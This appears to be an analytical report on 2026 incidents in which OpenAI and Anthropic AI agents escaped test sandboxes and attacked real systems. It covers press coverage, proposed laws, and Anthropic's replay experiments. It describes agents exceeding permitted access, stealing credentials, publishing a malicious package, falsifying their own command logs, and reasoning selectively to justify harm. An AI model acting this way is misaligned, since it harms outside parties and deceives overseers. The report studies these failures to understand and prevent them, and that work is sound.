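After the incident OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products, compared with the short, generic instructions that OpenAI uses when testing research models. (OpenAI names the ChatGPT harness in one part of the technical report and that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.)

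OpenAI gave the ratio but not the underlying rates. If, to take an invented baseline, 20% of runs compromised outside systems under the research set-up, at most 0.2% would do so under the product set-up. In 20,000 runs, that is at most 40 agents instead of 4,000. Even 40 could be too many if they shared a message board, because in July a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

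As with the renamed tools in the test by Sehwag and colleagues, the propensity depends on the model's set-up, so different people need different rates. A customer deciding whether to use a product needs the rate for that product, while someone responsible for the safety of OpenAI's tests needs the rate under test conditions. Applying the test rate to customers would exaggerate their risk, and using the product rate to show that the model is safe would ignore everyone who runs it differently, as OpenAI did in July.

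The set-up alone does not explain the intrusion. The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail, yet the agents spent days trying to get around that rule. Better instructions might well have stopped most of them, but a model that needs such instructions to leave other companies' servers alone is more dangerous than one that doesn't.

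The figure may also come from a different model than the one that led the attack. OpenAI shut down the persistent model in July and told METR that even its own researchers couldn't use it. If the experiments used GPT-5.6 Sol or some other model, the persistent model might have responded less well to the same instructions. Because OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

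### From stealing answers to fooling the scorer

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face "to obtain test solutions" and had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. This motive is easy to understand because it resembles that of a student stealing an exam paper.

The transcripts showed that agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any ExploitGym task within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag and reject it if the agent had cheated.

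Hundreds of agents therefore tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Some falsified the records of their own commands. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of these alterations were small tests. Other agents tried to learn how the scorer worked, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to find the scorer's code or records of earlier test runs there.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

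METR's main evidence about motive comes from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' recorded attempts, so at least 86 expressed interest in both. The scorer was the main motive for roughly 60%, and solutions or recorded attempts were the main motive for roughly 30%. An AI model classified the motives, and METR's researchers didn't have time to check its work in detail. They also thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

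The sample consists of agents that joined an attack already in progress, and the agents whose earlier work made it possible may have acted for other reasons. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have begun when one agent wanted to open a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test.

OpenAI's first explanation was therefore more incomplete than false. In its August summary, the company still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but acknowledged that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. Hugging Face also revised its account, publishing a fuller reconstruction on 27 July and later correcting the stated length of the attack, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

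The two explanations of motive suggest different fixes. If the agents had broken in only to get answers, OpenAI could have removed much of their reason to break in by keeping solutions off the internet. But these agents already had the answers, and many kept going because they had a false belief about the scorer. One sentence in the instructions explaining how the scorer worked might have prevented most of the attack, because the agents could have cheated successfully and stopped. OpenAI would then have recorded excellent scores on impossible tasks, and might not have found out until later that its agents would attack another company.

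## How the Hugging Face intrusion was explained to the public, and the remedies proposed

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 26 August, METR published what it had learned from the agents' transcripts. In the five weeks between, reporters, security experts, campaigners and members of Congress had to explain the intrusion from what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to release, and several of them proposed new laws on that basis.

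### How "rogue" got into the headlines

In the social amplification framework, each person or institution that passes on news of a risk also changes it. OpenAI's first statement contained many points that others could choose to emphasize. The company called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of models' growing hacking skill, and invited other companies' security teams to apply for access to its models. But it also acknowledged that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The first repair it listed was stricter control of its infrastructure, "at the cost of research velocity".

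The statement does not use the word "rogue". A day later, Deutsche Welle ran a report by Fatimah (2026) under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. On 23 July, NPR published *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Both headlines attributed the reporters' description to OpenAI, which made it look like a confession. The Associated Press wrote that "James Cameron did warn us", a reference to the director of *The Terminator*. Kasperson and colleagues thought that added symbols of this kind could change a message's effect more than anything else. Not every outlet added such language. On the first day, the news site Axios used the headline *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

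OpenAI's statement had made the reporters' choice easier by describing "hyperfocused" models "going to extreme lengths". In a commentary published by the Brussels university VUB, Ann Dooms argued that the company had encouraged people to treat the models as the main actors, and that this shielded serious technical blunders from scrutiny.

Coverage became less breathless after Hugging Face published its reconstruction on 27 July, as Bode noted in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*. Bode quoted a BBC report on how clumsily the agents had worked, repeating finished steps and covering their tracks badly. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that most of the agents' 17,600 actions had failed, and suggested that the agents may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. On this last point the calmer coverage was also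 mistaken, because METR later found hundreds of agents trying to disguise their cheating.

METR's report renewed concern about the incident. The technology newsletter Platformer wrote that the story had "roared back to life", and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a huge audience by describing the agents' successive message boards as three "AI civilisations".

The opinion research firm Engagious held focus groups on 13 and 20 August, more than three weeks after the disclosure. Most participants had never heard of the incident, according to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Focus groups aren't a representative sample, but this finding suggests that headlines may be a poor guide to public alarm.

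### What the experts and campaigners wanted

Security specialists mostly described the intrusion as a failure of containment. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab, and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Their diagnosis implies an engineering remedy, which is to build the sandbox properly and keep the safeguards on.

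Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was harsher. In an interview that the institute published, she said OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the incident. She wanted the company held accountable, and thought talk of autonomous models helped it avoid that.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) proposed laws based on this diagnosis. She wanted mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test models, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal tests. She argued that lawmakers who believe AI is too powerful to contain will choose a shutdown switch, which does nothing about a company that turns off its own safeguards without outside oversight. She also warned that a bad rule is hard to replace once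 companies have organised themselves around it, as happened with website cookie notices.

The computer scientist Cal Newport also blamed negligence, but of a different kind. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, he likened giving a language model hacking tools and running it unattended for days to strapping a weed cutter to a dog. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged the neighbours' cars, he argued, nobody would say it had gone rogue. His remedy was to stop building agents this way and use AI systems that plan by other methods. He didn't consider stronger containment enough on its own, because he thought such agents would always be unpredictable.

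Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He treated the intrusion as evidence of the danger of superintelligence, compared the most advanced models to biological weapons and renewed his call for an international ban.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, also saw the intrusion as a large step towards people losing control of AI. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, she called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". METR's request was more modest: it wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, The Decoder reported.

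Much of the disagreement between Klonick and Cotra is about the future. Klonick asks what would have protected Hugging Face in July, and good isolation and monitoring probably would have. Cotra worries that later models may find flaws faster than engineers can fix them. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The agents got back onto the internet within days of OpenAI's first repairs, which supports the researchers' view. But a shared server with shared passwords and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning was a weak test of containment, so July's events can't show how long a carefully built sandbox would have held.

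### Criti-hype

Klonick accused OpenAI of describing its failure in a way that advertised its product. She borrowed the term "criti-hype" from the technology historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself, so that a warning about a product's dangers also promotes its power. She read OpenAI's apology as an announcement that its system was advanced enough to hack a real company by accident. OpenAI had also enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives defenders access to its models. Klonick thought OpenAI had used the crisis to its advantage shortly before a planned public share sale, but she did not think it had staged the attack.

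Bode went further and called most rogue-AI stories self-serving marketing. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) took a middle position in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, writing that OpenAI had turned a major security failure into "a PR opportunity, but the implications are real".

The charge of hype is weak if "hype" means exaggeration, because OpenAI's central claim held up. The models had found and used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that stores and distributes software packages. OpenAI named the product on 28 July, and its maker, JFrog, confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. But a true account of the incident can still advertise what the models can do.

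The charge also implies that AI companies will give rogue-AI accounts because they gain from them. But on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems, and it stressed a faulty set-up. Anthropic may have had a commercial reason for this too, since it sells its models partly on their good character and a misbehaving model would hurt it more than a careless engineer. But if commercial interest can explain either account, it can't help a reader predict which one a company will give or decide which is correct.

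The publicity also worked against OpenAI, leading to demands for regulation and prompting Williams's question about trust. In September, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI would delay its share sale. The delay doesn't show what the company's publicists hoped for in July, but the incident can't have been very effective as marketing.

The term "criti-hype" fairly describes the emphasis of OpenAI's first statement. It fits the August technical report much less well, since that report described the company's missed warnings in detail. The report's plan of action covered network security, monitoring, model training and incident response, so OpenAI proposed fixes for both the agents and their environment.

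### Was it a door left open?

Klonick ended her essay by writing that the models "escaped because someone left the door open" and that Congress should regulate the door. The image fits a forgotten connection, such as the contractor's in the invented parcel-firm case, better than it fits this incident. OpenAI had stated the day before her essay that the test environment had no direct internet access and that the models had exploited an unknown flaw to get it, a flaw Klonick also mentions. A closer comparison would be a locked door with a defect nobody knew about, in a building whose owner had sent the guards home.

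Khlaaf's criticism of OpenAI was sound, and evidence that became public after she wrote strengthened it. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in May and had let the run continue after an alert in June. Her claim that basic practice would have prevented the incident is also plausible for the route the agents took. OpenAI could have copied the software packages in advance onto a server with no path to the internet. The agents then couldn't have reached the internet through that server, however many flaws they found in it.

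The image of a door leaves out the agents' role. A few agents refused to join the attack although they had the same path out as the rest, so the path alone can't explain why some joined and others refused.

Several critics argued that the models couldn't have gone rogue because they had no agenda of their own. Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University, put it most carefully, saying that the models had pursued their objective "further than their operators anticipated", which is different from deciding to rebel. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, wrote, "Machines don't have intent. They have instructions." He wanted safety standards for programming AI tools, so that people could measure errors and assign liability.

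These writers have a good case against the Terminator comparisons. But measuring propensity depends on whether a model goes beyond what people allowed it to do, not on whether it has intentions. In late July, Newport wrote that breaking through network restrictions and into servers was exactly what ExploitGym systems were designed to do. But the test's instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, so the agents broke the rules whether or not they had intentions. Newport's dog analogy also shows why propensity matters. The owner is to blame for the weed cutter, but anyone deciding whether to let the dog out again still needs to know how often it jumps fences.

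### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), stated that an OpenAI model "recently went rogue" and broke out of its test environment to attack Hugging Face. The Next Web wrote that the timing was "not a coincidence".

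The intrusion may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill, but it can't have inspired the text. The draft they posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about an attack (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). Lieu also had in mind an earlier event, from June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. In an opinion article, Lieu complained that Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument". Klonick drew the opposite lesson from the same episode, that the government already had a kill switch.

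The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give most of its new powers to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Setting aside for now whether the bill would cover the intrusion, its main provisions match the causes as follows.

| Provision | Cause it addresses | Likely effect on the July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must keep the ability to stop or shut down a model | Nobody stops the agents in time | Little, since OpenAI had this ability and used it on 19 July |
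| Companies must report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it | Organisational failure | Some, if OpenAI had reported what its staff saw in late May |
| DHS may order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Nobody stops the agents in time | Little, unless an earlier report had alerted DHS |
| After an order, companies must preserve the model and its activity records | Loss of evidence | None without an order, though such a duty might have saved records from the server that OpenAI rebuilt |
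| Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Organisational failure | Little, since the bill sets no standard for isolating or monitoring tests |

The reporting rule is the most useful of these, but its 15-day deadline is long compared with how quickly an AI agent can act. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a reportable incident, it could have waited until 12 July to tell DHS, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A report about the unauthorised internet access in late May would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack.

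Nothing in the bill would have required OpenAI to close the path out or to make its agents less likely to take it, so Klonick's complaint that the remedy doesn't fit the incident is largely right.

The bill would probably not have applied anyway. It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the episode would fall outside the law, while TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* said more cautiously that it "may not itself qualify". The bill could arguably still apply, because it describes red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment", and agents inside another company's servers have left one. But it leaves "other structured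 testing" undefined, and running models through a benchmark sounds very much like structured testing.

The definition of a covered company is another obstacle. To be covered, a company must offer the AI system to others and have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. OpenAI never sold the research model that ran most of the attacking agents. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in July 2026, so it earned nothing from customers in 2025. Neither model would make OpenAI a covered company unless a court took "such technology" to mean OpenAI's models in general. DHS could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. But it has no such power over the definition of an incident, so it could not remove the exclusion for testing.

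That exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company might test less if it had to report every instance to the government. Congress could keep this benefit by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement with the exclusion unchanged.

In late November the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which should give him more influence over the next Congress if the bill doesn't pass in this one. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, is closer to Klonick's list because it covers outside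 audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding their own obligations in those areas, which Lieu opposes.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

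The statement is about automated research and does not mention Hugging Face, sandboxes or hacking. Within a day, news organisations had linked it to the intrusion, and some headlines had presented it as a call for an immediate slowdown. A picture caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described AI workers calling for a slowdown "after extensive OpenAI security incident". Fortune (2026) reported more accurately that the signatories wanted the tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

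The intrusion may well have persuaded some people to sign, but the idea has other origins. Jasmine Wang coined "pacing" in this sense while working as a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them. They count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories, or about a third. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company also helped shape the wording (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

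The letter's proposals would not have isolated the package server or made anyone act on the June alert, but they might have addressed an earlier cause. Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had adopted increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic, despite warnings that these could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". If the report is right, competition was a latent condition of the kind Reason described, and the proposals are meant to address it. The signatories wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone. But the tools they asked for don't exist yet, and even if they did, someone would have to decide that a race to build better hacking models was a reason to use them.

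### Whether the frame changed anyone's mind

Klonick's central claim is that the existential framing "systematically selects for the wrong regulatory responses". To test this causal claim, researchers would need to compare the remedies people favour when given different accounts of the same incident, and no available study has done so for Hugging Face.

The polling that the bill's sponsors cited can't show an effect of the incident, because it was done beforehand. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters, polled on 10 and 11 June, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The public learned of the rogue agents at OpenAI six weeks later, on 21 July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a survey that ended two days before that disclosure, so it is useful only as a baseline.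 Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, based on a survey of 5,154 Americans between 5 July and 1 August. Comparing answers from before and after 21 July might reveal a shift, although other news from those weeks could also explain one.

YouGov asked the British public about such incidents afterwards. Of those who answered, 56% held the company that built and deployed the system most responsible, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered, while 14% didn't know. For prevention, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage and 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, both of which are on Klonick's list. The poll may be weaker evidence than it seems against the theory that talk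 of rogue AI leads people to blame companies less, even though YouGov itself wrote of "rogue AI outbreaks", because respondents may not have been able to choose the AI itself. That option is not among the published answers, which add up to 99%.

The focus groups by Engagious are the nearest thing to a test. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had warned of catastrophe, which did little to convince conservatives. In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped, hacked others and practised deception. Participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and some mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001*. But there was no control group, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. The new version mentioned Hollywood and science fiction, which may have prompted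 the film references. No participants heard the story told as a misconfiguration, so the improvement may have come from having a real example, however it was framed.

In the first round, participants also supported all six policies they heard about, including a kill switch and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is awkward for Klonick's argument. If the same is true of voters in general, the rogue-AI account may add urgency without determining which remedy people prefer.

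Nobody appears to have measured how common that account was in coverage of the intrusion. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* analysed 18,032 articles from 15 outlets and found that language attributing human-like thought to AI was present but not dominant. Those articles date from 2022 to 2024, before the intrusion.

Researchers could fill this gap inexpensively with an experiment like the German one on car crashes. They could give randomly chosen readers one of two accurate accounts of the intrusion, one beginning with the agents and the other with the shared server, and then ask them to choose between a kill switch, audits, liability and a ban. In the German study, changing only the wording affected how readers assigned blame but not their support for policies. Members of Congress may respond differently from ordinary readers, but in the one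 case with a dated draft, the remedy predated the story that supposedly led them to choose it.

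## Anthropic's incidents: an operational failure reconsidered, July to September 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic explained how its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It mainly blamed a misconfiguration that gave the models internet access they should not have had. Six weeks later, after rerunning the models from key moments in the incidents, it concluded that their behaviour was a bigger part of the problem than it had thought. The facts about the internet access had hardly changed, so the case is a good test of what a largely accurate account of a misconfiguration can miss.

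### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped the tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environment. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look.

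In the first incident, the made-up company had the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the hidden text from its intended target, found the real company's website and broke into it, gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model identified the system as real in its written reasoning but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

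In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dropped this objection, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to get further into the company's systems.

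In the third incident, an internal Anthropic research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application. It stopped later in the run, after concluding that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic concluded that this was "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been told they were offline and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It added that no model had pursued a goal of its own, and that the newest of the three had stopped without being told to. The company criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone and promised more training on that point, but most of its proposed fixes concerned test environments, monitoring and outside vendors.

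The behaviour occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That total includes runs in which the model found the hidden text quickly and never had to decide what to do about an open connection, so the rate doesn't measure the models' propensity for the behaviour. Anthropic gave no count of the runs in which a model got stuck or noticed that it was online. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to outside systems only after failing with their intended targets, much as OpenAI's agents had gathered on the message board when they couldn't solve their tasks.

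Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, warned clients in August that the operational explanation was important but "should not narrow the governance lesson too far". It also pointed out that both companies' accounts were largely self-reported and open to revision.

### The fourth incident and the change of diagnosis

Anthropic first revised its account on 31 August, when it named two alignment issues alongside the operational failure. It published the evidence on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and made two small factual corrections to the paper the next day.

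The assessment included a fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts for its July review, and the agent had missed a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The missing set contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

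In January, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times, but it also searched for other ways to reach the target. It found a machine belonging to an outside party, took administrator control of it, read one person's private information there and continued until it had used up its computing allowance.

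More importantly for the July account, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said it believed. Like the makers of the Therac-25, the company had accepted a mundane explanation before testing it, though Anthropic had called its account provisional and kept investigating.

The company now described two kinds of misalignment. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that help justify what it is doing. The second was recklessness, a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

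Anthropic had called the first of these "motivated reasoning" in August. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, objected that this was the language of intent and could mislead or alarm people. Their objection applies less to the September definitions, because researchers can test for both kinds of behaviour without deciding whether a model wants anything.

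In one test for bias, Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of computer output from the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

This gap probably exaggerates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while Mythos 5 was working on a task and often didn't discuss the matter. Mythos 5 had also been told that it was offline, which gave it good reason to think that what it encountered was simulated.

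A second test provides stronger evidence. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this in up to about 88% of its answers shortly after it decided to publish the package, but the figure was close to zero by the time it published. The false statement about being offline had been there from the start, and evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating, so neither can explain why the model acknowledged the risk less often.

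### How the replays worked

Answers to questions still depend on a model's self-reports, so Anthropic ran replay experiments, which measure the model's behavior.

The researchers cut off an incident's transcript at a chosen moment, such as the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. They then edited something just before that moment, for example by adding signs of a real system to the output of the last command. They kept the model and the rest of the transcript, including the model's own earlier actions, the same, and let the model continue from there many times. When a replay lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the outside computers' responses. An AI grader recorded whether the model had taken the harmful action, and the researchers compared the results with replays of the unedited transcript.

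| Model and moment | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | Nothing | Acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays |
| | Clearer signs that the internet was real | Acted outside its sandbox in about 45% |
| | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never published the package by its original route |
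| Opus 4.7, during its attack on the real company | Nothing | Accessed the company's site in about 69% |
| | A record showing that the business was years old | Accessed it in about 67% |
| | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Accessed it in about 23%, almost always only to read |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never accessed it |
| Research model, on recognising a real company | Nothing | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
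| | A fictional company name in place of the real one | Never stopped |
| | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the company was real | Always stopped |

The researchers used a different measure for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models against one another.

If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. With clearer signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and proceeded "regardless".

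Mythos 5's belief made some difference, since an unambiguous statement stopped it from using the original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated registry instead. It therefore behaved like a hunter who fires at a movement in the bushes unless somebody shouts. The hunter may honestly think it is probably a deer, but that isn't enough to justify firing, and Mythos 5 never ran a systematic check.

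Evidence that the company was real unsurprisingly made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which already knew this, but the model did react to evidence about permission. In follow-up questions, it claimed to be authorised 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. Unprompted, it questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

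The two models therefore seem to need different remedies. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have protected the company that Opus 4.7 attacked. In July, Anthropic suggested that such a list would probably have kept its models off the internet, but the replays make this less certain for Mythos 5. It stopped in 90% of replays when researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in bounds immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns separated the reminder from the action. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the beginning would have had to remain effective over many turns. The instruction might still have worked by keeping the model from pursuing out-of-bounds systems in the first place, which a replay starting in the middle can't test.

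The replays have other weaknesses. A replayed model inherits its own earlier misbehaviour, so it may continue a pattern it wouldn't have started afresh. An inserted line can look artificial, and the researchers couldn't check all the graders' decisions by hand. These problems affect the absolute percentages more than the comparisons between edited and unedited replays, because they should be about equal in both.

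Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal state. They gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was less sure it was in a simulation than its written output suggested, but these tools can produce false explanations, and the company did not treat the evidence as decisive.

### The model that stopped

Anthropic's most hopeful evidence in July was that its newest model had recognised a real target and stopped. The company warned against concluding too much from three incidents, but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

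When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run may have been lucky. Anthropic couldn't determine how lucky it was. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions and would almost certainly stop eventually. If the same considerations kept leading it to the same decision, it might never stop.

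The research model also behaved much better when researchers edited its instructions to say that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. In the original run, the environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, and the model kept searching. In every replay with the edited instructions, it gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

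This result supports part of the July account. A working exit might have prevented both the research model's attack and the one in January, when the early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. The harness was therefore at fault in a way Anthropic had not recognised in July, when it focused on the internet connection and the instructions.

### Testing newer models in a simulation

Anthropic also tested whether its newer models would do the same. Replaying another model's transcript is a poor test, because the newer model starts partway through an attack it didn't begin. Anthropic therefore built a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and ran it from the beginning. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as publishing a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

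| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasised, but somewhat worse than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. On this test, Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the models did not improve steadily from one generation to the next.

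The percentages don't measure how often these models would cause harm in ordinary use, because an AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often customers give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions. Another problem, which is difficult to avoid, is that in every harmful run the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that attacks a company it knows is simulated might leave a real one alone, but Mythos 5's record on the real internet is a reason not to rely on that.

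In another simulation, Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This result gives some support to the theory that OpenAI's agents learned to work around obstacles because training had rewarded it.

### What better isolation would have prevented

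Anthropic still holds that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it calls the configuration error their proximate cause. Nothing in the replays contradicts this. The models used a path that was already open, none of them tried to hide what it had done, and each worked alone on its assigned task.

But the company also argues that Claude should behave well when other protections fail, and its tests suggest why a sealed environment might not be enough. On tasks that could be completed only by getting past the boundary of a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, although its chart puts the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70%.) Closing the connection would have prevented these models' attacks on the companies,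 but a model that looks for another way out when it is stuck is a problem in other environments too.

The revised account also led to remedies that a search for open connections would not have found. While preparing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The company chose the other version because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. It now regards leaving them out as a mistake. Researchers later trained a copy of the model with more of these exercises, and its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

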